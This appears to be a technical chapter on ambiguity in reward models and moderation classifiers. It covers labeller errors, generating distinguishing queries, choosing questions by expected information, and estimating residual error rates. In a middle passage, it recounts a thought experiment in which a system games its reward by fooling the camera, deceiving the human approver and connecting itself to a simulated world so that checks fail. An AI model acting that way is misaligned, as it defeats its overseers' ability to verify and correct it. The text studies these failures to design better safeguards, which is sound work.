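Patterned errors occur when labellers make the same mistake on the same kind of input. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several in preference data. Annotators may prefer longer answers, prefer fluent answers that are wrong, or gradually change their standards. The book recommends controlling for length, adding fact-checks and expert labels, and auditing labels periodically.

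The most difficult case is when labels depend on how good an input looks. Suppose labellers always approve what looks good to them, and everything that looked good in the training data really was good. The rules "is good" and "looks good to the labeller" then fit every label. They differ only on inputs that would fool the labeller, so asking for a label on one of those inputs would produce the wrong answer and eliminate the correct rule.

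More labels of the same kind can never make the "is good" rule fit the labels better than the "looks good" rule, because "looks good" agrees with every label by definition. The "is good" rule disagrees with the label whenever something fooled the labeller.

If the training data contain systematic labelling mistakes, the correct rule may not count as a competing model. Suppose labellers preferred a fluent wrong answer in 50 of 1,000 comparisons and otherwise chose correctly. Measured against their labels, a model that predicts what sounds right makes no errors, while one that predicts what is right makes 50. McNemar's test gives 50²/50 = 50, far above the 3.84 needed to reject the correct model. With 10,000 comparisons and the same rate of mistakes, the statistic rises to 500, so a larger dataset makes the wrong rule look better supported.

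In 2016, Taylor and colleagues gave the example of training a system to put food in a room. People place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or someone in the room presses a button whenever there is food. The training data fit both real food and convincing fakes, so the system could earn the same approval by placing a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricking the person into pressing the button.

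Moving the camera would distinguish a picture of a sandwich from a real one, because the picture is obviously flat from a new angle. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a system should represent a situation by what it predicts about future observations, including the results of actions nobody has taken yet. The picture and the sandwich would then count as different even though the camera's current image is the same.

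Other checks on reward models and safety classifiers follow the same principle. Developers can run a piece of code, look up a citation, or wait to see whether a moderation decision survives an appeal. A labeller with more time or expertise can also notice what a hurried one misses. Methods that train models to disagree may help find the cases worth checking, but settling those cases requires evidence that the same trick would not distort.

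Cases where someone independently knows the truth also help. In the sandwich example, a person could put a real sandwich in the room, and the system could use that situation as its reference for success. For a reward model, developers could write 50 fluent answers with deliberate errors, pair each with a correct answer, and mix the pairs into the labellers' work. If labellers chose the wrong answer in 20 of the 50 pairs, they would be fooled an estimated 40% of the time, with a 95% interval from 26% to 55%. Developers could also use the same pairs, labelled with the known truth, to test which reward models had learned to reward accuracy rather than fluency.

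These checks can fail too. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that unplugs its camera and scale and connects itself to a simulated world, where every future observation matches what it would see with a real sandwich. Moving the camera would then reveal nothing. They suggest also using evidence from just before the switch, when the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, but had not worked this out in detail. Deliberate errors only measure how often labellers miss the kinds of mistake that someone already knows how to make.

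## Finding and choosing the inputs to have labelled

After setting aside contested inputs and checking for patterned label errors, a team still has to resolve the ambiguity. It does this with distinguishing queries, which are inputs it sends to a human because competing models answer them differently. The four comment rules conflict on 10% of comments, or 100,000 a day on a site that receives a million. Moderators can read only a few of these, so the team has to choose which ones to send.

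### Searching a pool

The simplest way to find candidates is to run the competing models on a pool of unlabelled user comments and keep those on which the models disagree. Moderators can usually judge these comments because real users wrote them. The number of similar comments in the pool also shows how much traffic a label will affect.

Pools often miss rare cases. If one comment in 100,000 is of a certain kind, the site receives about ten of them a day, but a pool of 10,000 comments has only about a 10% chance of containing any. For reward models, a pool of responses from the current language model also lacks the unusual responses that the model may learn to produce during RLHF.

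A team can instead create inputs. One way is to edit real ones, for example by deleting the attack from a comment and keeping the insult word, but someone must first suspect that the word and the attack are separate features. An automated search needs only the competing models, because it looks for any input on which they disagree.

### Generating inputs that divide reward models

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes such a search, called ReQueST, for agents that act in a simulated environment. Its example is the trolley problem, in which a train driver can switch tracks. One reward function minimises the number of people harmed, and another forbids diverting the train towards anyone. The two agree whenever either track is empty or the current track has fewer people, which covers almost every ordinary journey. They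 disagree when the train is heading for five people and one person is on the other track, so a question about that case can tell them apart.

ReQueST trains a generative model on recordings of random behaviour, so that it can produce new sequences of events. It then looks for sequences that score highly on one of four measures:

- disagreement among an ensemble of reward models
- high predicted reward
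- low predicted reward
- difference from the sequences that people have already labelled

A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. Searching for high predicted reward can reveal errors that the whole ensemble shares, which searching for disagreement would miss.

Each search maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J is one of the four measures, p(τ) is the probability of the sequence τ under the generative model, and λ controls how realistic the sequence must be.

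Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and started the test in the opposite corner, near a trap. Two other methods could collect labels only for places the agent reached in training. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

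That comparison favours ReQueST, because the researchers designed the task so that ordinary exploration would miss the trap. Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with random samples from the same generative model, which is a fairer test. ReQueST did clearly better in the racing game, but on the digits and the navigation task it mainly learned faster. All the labels came from simulated users who always knew the true reward, so the experiments don't show whether people could have answered the questions.

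Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, apply the same idea to language. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. The language model's own reward is

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

as long as the target model's score r₁ is above its average for ordinary responses to the prompt. Searching for plain disagreement would be less useful, because both models might think a response is good and differ only about how good. A large λ, typically around 10, pushes the search towards responses that the second model thinks are bad. With equal weights, the success rate in a controlled test fell from 93% to 16%.

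The researchers tried this on three leading reward models. For each model, four annotators compared 50 of the resulting pairs, in which the model preferred the generated response to an ordinary one. The annotators preferred the ordinary response in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Two simpler searches succeeded 13% to 24% of the time.

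Only the controlled test concerns ambiguity in the strict sense. Its two reward models were competing models, because they differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. In the tests on leading reward models, the second model was a different product, trained separately, so a conflict may show only that one of the two learned from worse data.

In the controlled test, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 on the generated responses, which had much more disagreement than ordinary responses. On ordinary responses it was −0.05, so disagreement was almost no help in identifying the bad ones. A team that sorts ordinary responses by disagreement may therefore find few real errors near the top of the list.

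Bukharin and colleagues then retrained reward models without collecting any labels from people. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, marking the generated response as the worse one in each pair. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful examples, and language models using the new reward models could train for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. The whole process took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

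Automatic labelling saves money but assumes that the second reward model is right. In 21% of the pairs for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the annotators did not agree that the generated response was worse, so automatic labels for those pairs would have been wrong or at least doubtful. Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that the search misses bad responses that every reward model scores highly.

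### Scenarios on which language models disagree

A search for disagreement can also test the written policy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this for model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a language model should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Three language models then wrote requests in which the two values in each pair conflict, as well as versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs.

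This produced over 410,000 scenarios, and twelve language models responded to them. Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the scenario's two values. Disagreement on a scenario was the standard deviation of the scores across the twelve models, calculated separately for each value, with the larger result used. More than 70,000 scenarios had a standard deviation of at least 1.5, which counted as substantial disagreement and requires at least two models to differ by three points or more.

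Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which had published a detailed specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether these five models' responses complied with it. A response counted as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Source of 1,000 random scenarios | At least one of the five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
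| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

We would expect at least one model to fail more often when responses vary, because a varied set is more likely to include a bad response. The last column is better evidence of a problem with the specification. If five models respond in different ways and the judges accept none of the responses, the specification may contain two requirements that no response can meet together. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found contradictory principles and ambiguous wording. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of scenarios with high disagreement among them and 0.7% of those with low disagreement.

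The exact rates depend on the judges, who agreed with one another only about 70% of the time (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). If a single judge's objection counted as a failure, all five models would fail in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios. The scenarios are also deliberate dilemmas, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary requests. Many of these scenarios would be better sent to whoever writes the specification than to annotators, who would have to guess what it meant.

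### How generated inputs go wrong

A search for disagreement won't necessarily produce sensible text. Adv-RM found that the three reward models gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, had nonsense in the middle or lacked punctuation. These errors matter because a language model trained with the reward model might learn to produce such responses too. But we don't need a human label to know that nonsense is bad, and the label doesn't help determine whether the reward model rewards accuracy or length.

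Other generated inputs are impossible to judge. For example, digit classifiers may split evenly over an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, but the image has no correct label. If moderators can only guess, their answers don't help choose between the models, however strongly the models disagree. The models' probabilities cannot be used to detect this problem, because they come from labels on ordinary inputs. Moderators therefore need a "can't tell" option, and the team should drop inputs that often get this answer.

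In ReQueST, λ controls how realistic the queries are, and its best value varied by task. For the digits, an intermediate value worked best. The navigation task required unrealistic sequences because the agent could not otherwise ask about the trap. In the racing game, where training and test conditions were similar, ReQueST did best when it used only realistic sequences. Reddy and colleagues note that people may struggle to interpret and label queries far from ordinary experience. Most moderation is probably closer to the racing game, because moderators have to judge what users actually write.

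Generators also produce repetitive examples. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs from Adv-RM made the resulting language models worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Zhang and colleagues reduced repetition by choosing a subset of scenarios whose embeddings were as far apart as possible, giving extra weight to those with high disagreement. However, this method keeps scenarios that resemble no others.

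The team can check generated comments with little effort by mixing them with real ones and asking moderators which could plausibly appear on the platform. If a generated comment reveals a plausible conflict, the team can look for similar real comments and ask about those instead.

### Halving the competing models

Suppose for now that every label is correct. Each label then eliminates all the models that predicted the opposite label. The most useful input is one that divides the remaining models evenly, because either label eliminates half of them. Finding the right model among N takes at least log₂ N such labels.

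Labelling one word-only comment and one attack-only comment is enough to identify any of the four comment rules, because each comment divides the rules two against two in a different way.

Even splits are less common among real models. Six answers would narrow the 35 ToxiGen models to one if every text divided them evenly, but the typical split is about 5 to 30, so an answer that supports the majority removes only about five.

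Elimination is risky when labels can be wrong. If moderators make independent mistakes 5% of the time, at least one of the two answers will be wrong in almost 10% of cases, and the team will keep the wrong rule and discard the right one. A safer method is to give each model a weight and change the weights after each answer. If model k has weight w_k and gives probability P_k(a) to answer a, its new weight is

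$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\,P_k(a)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(a)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The table shows how the four rules' weights change if they start out equal and moderators pass a word-only comment, then flag an attack-only one.

| Rule | Start | After the word-only comment | After the attack-only comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 25% | 47.5% | 90.25% |
| Both | 25% | 47.5% | 4.75% |
| Either | 25% | 2.5% | 4.75% |
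| Word | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

The attack rule ends up with a weight of 90% rather than 100%, and the other rules can regain weight if later answers support them. A second pair of answers that agreed with the first would raise the attack rule's weight to 99.4%.

### How many answers to collect

We can separate just two rules by counting the answers that favour each. If moderators are wrong with probability e, each answer multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/e in favour of the rule it supports. Opposing answers cancel, so the odds depend only on their starting value and the difference between the two counts. If the odds start even, 99% confidence requires a difference large enough to bring them to 99 to 1.

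| Wrong answers | Each answer multiplies the odds by | Lead needed for 99% confidence | Average number of answers to get that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12 | 59 |

As noise increases, the number of answers needed grows faster than the required lead. At 40% noise, the team needs a lead of 12, but wrong answers keep reducing the lead, so reaching it takes about 59 answers on average. If 40% of moderators disagree with the rest about some kind of comment, it is probably contested, and writing a clearer policy would cost less than collecting 59 labels.

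The calculation depends on an accurate error rate. If a team assumes 5% but moderators are wrong 20% of the time on these comments, a lead of two gives 94% confidence, not the 99.7% the team would calculate. Error rates measured on ordinary comments may be too low here, because unfamiliar comments may be harder to judge.

The answers must also be independent, which repeated answers often aren't. A moderator who answers the same question twice will usually repeat the same mistake. Different moderators may share a misleading instruction or a gap in their knowledge of slang, or they may see a colleague's verdict before giving their own. The comment itself can also mislead everyone, for instance if it quotes an insult without quotation marks.

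Mistakes that moderators share limit how sure we can be about which rule is right. If there is a 2% chance that a comment misleads most moderators, we can never be more than 98% sure, however many of them we ask about it. A second comment of the same kind, with its own separate 2% chance, could raise the limit to 99.96%. It is therefore usually better to spread ten answers over five comments than to collect them all on one, and to use moderators with different backgrounds. Spreading the answers out doesn't help if the same mistake affects every comment of that kind, as it would with unfamiliar slang.

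### Choosing by expected information

Halving does not account for how reliable the answers are. Expected information includes it by measuring how much we expect an answer to reduce our uncertainty about which model is right. It equals the disagreement score used to separate ambiguity from label noise, computed with the models' current weights.

If the four rules have equal weights and 5% of answers are wrong, a label on a word-only comment provides 0.71 bits of information on average. Another comment might divide the rules just as evenly but concern a subject on which 40% of answers are wrong, in which case its label would provide only 0.03 bits. Halving would rate the two comments as equally good choices for labelling.

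The score also falls as answers arrive. After one answer about a word-only comment, a second would provide only 0.17 bits. After two answers that agree, a third would provide 0.01 bits. An answer about an attack-only comment would still provide 0.71 bits, so the method moves on to that kind without anyone defining the two kinds.

This works only if the team updates the weights after each answer, but the team usually sends moderators a batch of comments. Word-only and attack-only comments start with the same score, so the top 100 might all be of one kind, leaving the question about the other kind unanswered. A simple fix is to group similar comments and take a few from each group. Zhang and colleagues' method of selecting scenarios would serve the same purpose.

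Expected information is also zero wherever all the models in the ensemble make the same mistake. A team can guard against this by spending part of its budget on inputs chosen for other reasons, as ReQueST does.

### Results compared with random choice

Choosing questions takes extra work, so it should beat labelling random inputs by a clear margin. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

Zhou and Biyik tested three ways of choosing comparisons, each combined with five methods of representing uncertainty, on 12 simulated control tasks with a budget of 60 questions. Only choosing by expected information did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. Choosing by simple disagreement, or by the uncertainty of the average prediction, sometimes did worse than random choice. These labels were synthetic, and no method predicted labels well when they came from many human annotators with different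 preferences. The policies trained on the resulting reward models performed similarly across the uncertainty methods.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of selection rules on language. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote a response, and an ensemble of small heads estimated each response's score and uncertainty. Each rule then picked two responses, and a large language model, not a human, judged which was better. The researchers trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the starting model scored 0.290. They also fine-tuned a language model directly on the same datasets.

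| How the pair of responses was chosen | Reward model's gain | Compared with random | Fine-tuned model's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.297 | +0.019 | 0.016 |
| Two likely winners (Double Thompson Sampling) | 0.224 | −0.054 | 0.023 |
| Likely winner and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 0.230 | −0.048 | 0.016 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 0.312 | +0.034 | 0.127 |
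| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | +0.061 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain comparison did not reliably improve the reward model, since they count differences of less than 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. In the fine-tuned model, it did worse than random choice. The two methods that look for strong responses also did worse than random choice, because they often paired two good answers and so produced few clear contrasts. The researchers' own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did best by looking for pairs with a large difference in quality.

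Melikidze and colleagues report that their methods matched or beat others with one-sixth of the data. This result is for fine-tuned language models, which did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the original dataset, so a team that wants a better reward model should expect a much smaller reduction in data.

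These results don't settle whether uncertainty is a good guide to ambiguous inputs. RewardBench 2 measures general accuracy, and a label that resolves one rare conflict would hardly change the score. The uncertainty in this study also came from the spread of each response's raw scores, so constants that depend only on the prompt may have hidden real differences between comparisons.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a different reason why uncertainty alone can waste labels. Suppose the estimated difference between two responses' scores is 3, give or take 2. The estimate is imprecise, but the first response is clearly better. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5. This interval is much narrower, but it includes zero, so either response could be better. Their simpler method asks about the pair with the largest value of

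$$D - |m|$$

where m is the estimated difference and D is the margin of error. The values here are −1 and 0.3, so the method chooses the second pair.

Zhao and Jun prove that their method can need far fewer labels than always asking about the widest interval. In their example, there are d unrelated comparisons, one with a small true score difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. Always asking about the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their method takes about d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, although unspecified constants could change both figures. The proof assumes that the correct reward function is a weighted sum of known features. They also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data.

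This advice suits Zhao and Jun's aim, which is to get the order of every pair right, however close. *ActiveUltraFeedback* had a different aim and found that near-ties make poor training data. At a difference of 0.1, people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, so few teams would want to collect 100 labels to find out which one it is.

A small estimated difference does not by itself show ambiguity, either. The average difference is zero if one reward model scores the first response 3 points higher and another scores it 3 points lower, but also if both predict a tie. A label would provide 0.72 bits of information in the first case and none in the second.

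### Which question to ask first

Even perfect information about the models may be information that nobody needs. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) imagines a system that has learned from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes and asks about whatever the examples left open. It asks about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second, and its programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy human-shaped things in the good outcomes need brains.

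All three questions are genuine ambiguities, so a disagreement score won't necessarily rank the one about brains first. One remedy is to give unlikely rules less weight. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. A child who hears three different horses called "horse" will apply the word to all horses, but not to all animals or to every horse except one breed. We could likewise give the ordinary attack rule a weight of 99% and a rule that forbids attacks except on public holidays a weight of 1%. A label on an attack posted on a holiday would then provide 0.04 bits of information instead of 0.71.

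Another remedy is to predict what the operators care about. Soares points out that a system with a good enough model of people could already work out that they care more about brains than breezes. The difficulty is making the system use that knowledge correctly.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try a small version of this with a robot arm. In one task, the arm carries a cup of coffee past a person and a laptop, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker lying nearby. A person first demonstrates the task but may pay little attention to some features, such as how close the cup comes to people. The method then sorts the features into three groups:

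- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps what it learned.
- For relevant features that the person neglected, it discards what it learned and starts with no opinion.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, such as the distance to the apple, it assumes a weight near zero.

It then picks comparisons by expected information, which now favours the neglected features, and shows the person which features to concentrate on. In simulation, this starting point improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when few questions were asked. In a user study, both the starting point and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

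This approach needs a list of features, which reward models for language don't usually have. Merker and colleagues also rely on the language model to judge which features are relevant, which reduces the number of trivial questions but risks missing an important one. If the language model wrongly judged a feature irrelevant, people would rarely see questions about it, and would read in the explanation that they should ignore it when they answer.

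A platform can set labelling priorities more directly by estimating how much harm its errors do. Reddy and colleagues say the ideal measure of a question is its value of information, which is how much better the agent would perform after learning the answer. They could not calculate this for their agents, but a rough version is easy to calculate for a classifier that only flags or passes comments. Suppose each kind of comment in the table has a 50% chance of breaking the policy, and wrongly removing a comment does 1 unit of harm. The other harm values are invented for illustration.

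| Kind of comment | Number per day | Cost of missing a violation | Expected daily cost of passing them all | Expected daily cost of flagging them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 60,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Attack only | 40,000 | 5 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Veiled threat | 200 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Over 5,000 words | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A disagreement score would rank all four equally, while ranking by expected loss puts the very long comments last. The loss from the veiled threats depends on what the current classifier does with them. If it passes them, the platform expects to lose 100,000 units a day, as much as on the attack-only comments, although the attack-only comments are 200 times as numerous. But once the platform knows that the veiled threats are ambiguous, it can flag them all, losing only 100 units, and wait for an answer.

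A label is therefore worth the expected cost of the better of the two temporary choices. Either choice for word-only comments would cost 30,000 units a day until moderators answered, so the platform should ask about those first. It should still immediately change how it handles veiled threats. If the platform sends ambiguous comments to human reviewers instead, the cost of reviewing them replaces the cost of the temporary choice.

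These estimates can be useful even if they are very rough, because the differences are so large. Recognising what a group of comments has in common is harder, since the models' outputs show only that they disagree. Before collecting any labels, the team can show moderators one example from each group and ask how serious a mistake would be. Moderators would probably see within seconds that a veiled threat matters more than a comment's length, and the team could then use its labels on the groups they consider serious.

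## Estimating how much ambiguity remains

Answers to distinguishing queries improve a model, but they don't show how often it is still wrong. A reviewer needs an estimate of the remaining error rate on a specified set of inputs, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The reviewer also needs to know how many of the labels came from inputs on which the competing models agree, because those inputs usually account for most of the uncertainty.

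### What disagreement alone shows

If two binary classifiers disagree on a share d of inputs, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those inputs. Their error rates add up to at least d, so at least one classifier is wrong on at least d/2 of all inputs. The word rule and the attack rule disagree on 10% of comments, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 5% of comments. The same holds for two reward models that rank a share d of response pairs in opposite orders.

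Agreement between models does not prove that they are correct. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out that two experts who disagree cannot both be fully correct, while two who agree completely could have any score, including zero. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies this logic to language models that grade other models' answers. Its test raises an alarm only if, for every possible set of correct answers, at least one judge would miss the required accuracy. The alarm is never false, but judges that make the same mistakes won't set it off.

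The d/2 lower limit can also be far below the true error rate. On the DynaHate test set, pairs of the ToxiGen models that Gomez and colleagues trained disagreed on 8.4% of texts on average, so their average error rate must be at least 4.2%. The reference model for that group was wrong on 42% of the texts.

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger claim that the disagreement between two training runs roughly equals the test error. Suppose a share p of training runs flag a certain kind of input, and the same share p of those inputs are violations. Two random runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a single run is wrong with the same probability. The argument requires the ensemble to be well calibrated. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can get worse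 as disagreement rises, and that checking it on new data requires labels. On DynaHate, the disagreement rule would have predicted an error of about 8%.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 judges with human labels on three datasets about whether one sentence follows from or explains another. All 32 contradicted the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items respectively, whereas independent errors would have produced far fewer than one. Some of those items may be hard, and some of the human labels may be wrong, but even unanimous judges did not always agree with people.

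### Labelling both groups of inputs

To estimate the error rate, we need to label inputs where the models agree as well as inputs where they disagree. Suppose a platform has 100,000 comments. On 2% of them, at least one competing model disagrees with the deployed classifier. Moderators label 200 random comments from each group, and for now we assume their labels are correct.

| | Models disagree | Models agree |
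|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Errors found | 80 | 1 |
| Estimated error rate | 40% | 0.5% |
| Estimated number of errors | 800 | 490 |
| Standard error, as a share of all comments | 0.07 points | 0.49 points |

This is a stratified estimate, which means that it weights each group's error rate by the group's size:

$$\hat R = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{m_h}}$$

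Here group h contains N_h of the N comments and has m_h labels and an estimated error rate of p̂_h. The overall estimate is 1,290 errors in 100,000, or 1.3%.

About 98% of the variance comes from the comments on which the models agree. One error in 200 of these comments is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 2.35%. That would bring the overall rate to 3.1%, even if the other group's 40% error rate were exact.

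Finding no errors in a sample of 200 would not rule out an error rate of about 1.5% among the 98,000 comments. If the true rate were p, the chance of 200 correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 1.5%. At that rate, the comments would contain almost 1,500 errors, nearly twice the estimate for the disputed group. After n labels without an error, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels without an error.

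The standard error is smallest when each group receives labels in proportion to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), a rule called Neyman allocation. If the true rates are 40% for disputed comments and 0.5% for the others, this rule assigns 50 of the 400 labels to disputed comments and 350 to the others.

| How the platform spends 400 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all comments | 0.56 points |
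| 200 from each group | 0.49 points |
| 50 disputed, 350 undisputed | 0.39 points |

A random sample would need about 820 labels to match the last row. So most of the labels for testing the classifier should go to comments on which the models agree, even though disputed comments are usually the best ones to label for improving it.

### Weighting each label

Active testing generalises this from groups to individual inputs. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) chooses test inputs one at a time, favouring those on which the model is likely to be wrong, and then corrects the estimate for that preference. Without the correction, the estimate would be much too high. In the example, the uncorrected error rate is 81 out of 400 labelled comments, or 20%, about 16 times the stratified estimate.

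The correction gives less weight to inputs that were more likely to be chosen. For a pool of N inputs and M labels, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = \frac{(M-m) + (N-M)\,u_m/q_m}{N-m}$$

where L_m is the loss on the mth chosen input (1 for an error and 0 otherwise, if we want the error rate), q_m is the probability with which the method chose that input at that step, and u_m = 1/(N − m + 1) is the probability it would have had in a purely random choice among the remaining inputs. If all the remaining inputs are equally likely, every weight is 1. If M is small compared with N, the weight is close to 1/(Nq_m), and the rest of the formula accounts for never choosing the same input twice.

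If each choice in the example is equally likely to come from either group, a particular disputed comment has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being chosen each time and a weight of about 0.04. A particular undisputed comment has a 1 in 196,000 chance and a weight of about 1.96. The weighted errors add up to 80 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96 = 5.16, and dividing by 400 gives 1.3% again.

The estimate is correct on average whatever the selection probabilities, provided that every input has some chance of being selected. If a method never selected undisputed comments, no weighting could account for the errors among them. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability, which also prevents any single label from receiving an enormous weight.

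Ideally, the probability of choosing an input to label is proportional to the tested model's expected loss on it, which we don't know. Kossen and colleagues estimate this loss with a surrogate, a separate model that predicts the correct labels. To measure an error rate, they choose each input with probability proportional to the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the tested model's answer is wrong. Ensembles made good surrogates, and adding more networks seemed to help more than making each network larger. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

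The disagreement score that separates ambiguity from label noise works poorly here. Kossen and colleagues found that it did worse than the model's plain predictive uncertainty, because the score is low for inputs whose labels are inherently uncertain. Training on those labels would improve the model little, but the model's errors on those inputs still count towards its error rate.

### Label savings on language models

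Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to use the method on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Instead of retraining the surrogate after each label, they used a language model with a few dozen labelled examples in its prompt and did not update it afterwards. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. Across four text-classification datasets, the median reduction in squared error was 32% compared with random sampling. Since the squared error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the number of labels, this means roughly a third fewer labels for the same error.

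On one dataset, posts from a white-supremacist forum of which 11% were labelled as hate speech, the benefit of active testing depended on the model. With 100 labels and a 70-billion-parameter surrogate, active testing reduced the squared error by 36% for a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen examples, but by only 5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. With 200 labels, it did slightly worse than random sampling on the larger model. A team testing its best classifier may therefore get less than the average improvement.

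Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that individual weights did not beat random sampling when models wrote out their answers in full. The surrogate sometimes gave a low probability to a question that the tested model found hard, and the resulting large weight then dominated the estimate. They returned to groups:

1. A cheaper model answers each question ten times.
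2. Questions on which all ten answers have the same meaning form one group. The rest form four more, according to how much the answers vary.
3. Each group receives labels in proportion to N_h(√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75), where p_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one.
4. People label random questions within each group, and the stratified formula gives the estimate.

Without the added 0.75, questions on which the cheaper model never varies would seem to need almost no labels. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling, with an average reduction of 22.9%. In one case, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 random ones. None of the benchmarks concerned safety or human preferences.

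A single test also needs its own measure of uncertainty. Berrada and colleagues resample the weighted losses with replacement and measure how much the estimate varies. Their 95% intervals for the size of the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. For error counts, an exact upper limit is safer than resampling. If moderators find no errors among the undisputed comments, every resample will also contain none, so resampling will show no uncertainty about a group whose error rate could be 1.5%.

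### Mistakes in the test labels

Wrong labels distort the estimate most where models agree. In the example, one undisputed error counts as much as 49 disputed ones. If the label behind that error was a moderator's mistake, the estimate should fall from 1.3% to 0.8%.

Berrada and colleagues had this problem with a dataset of film reviews. With 400 labels, active testing of the 70-billion-parameter model had more than three times the squared error of random sampling. They inspected the 45 reviews on which the model was most confidently "wrong" and found that 75% had incorrect labels. Removing reviews with a high loss solved the problem. This was a reasonable way to diagnose it, but a team that removed high-loss reviews without checking their labels would also discard the classifier's worst real errors.

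With moderators who mislabel 5% of comments, we would expect about ten false errors among 200 undisputed comments, far more than the one real error. It is possible to correct for this arithmetically. If moderators wrongly contradict a correct answer at rate f and wrongly accept an incorrect one at rate g, an apparent error rate a implies a true rate of

$$\frac{a-f}{1-f-g}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses it as one of its simpler comparison methods when estimating a toxic-comment classifier's error rate from a language-model judge's noisy labels. If f and g are both 5%, an apparent rate of 5.45% gives a true rate of 0.5%. If they are actually 4%, the true rate is 1.6%, so overestimating the moderators' error rates by one percentage point makes the estimate less than a third of what it should be.

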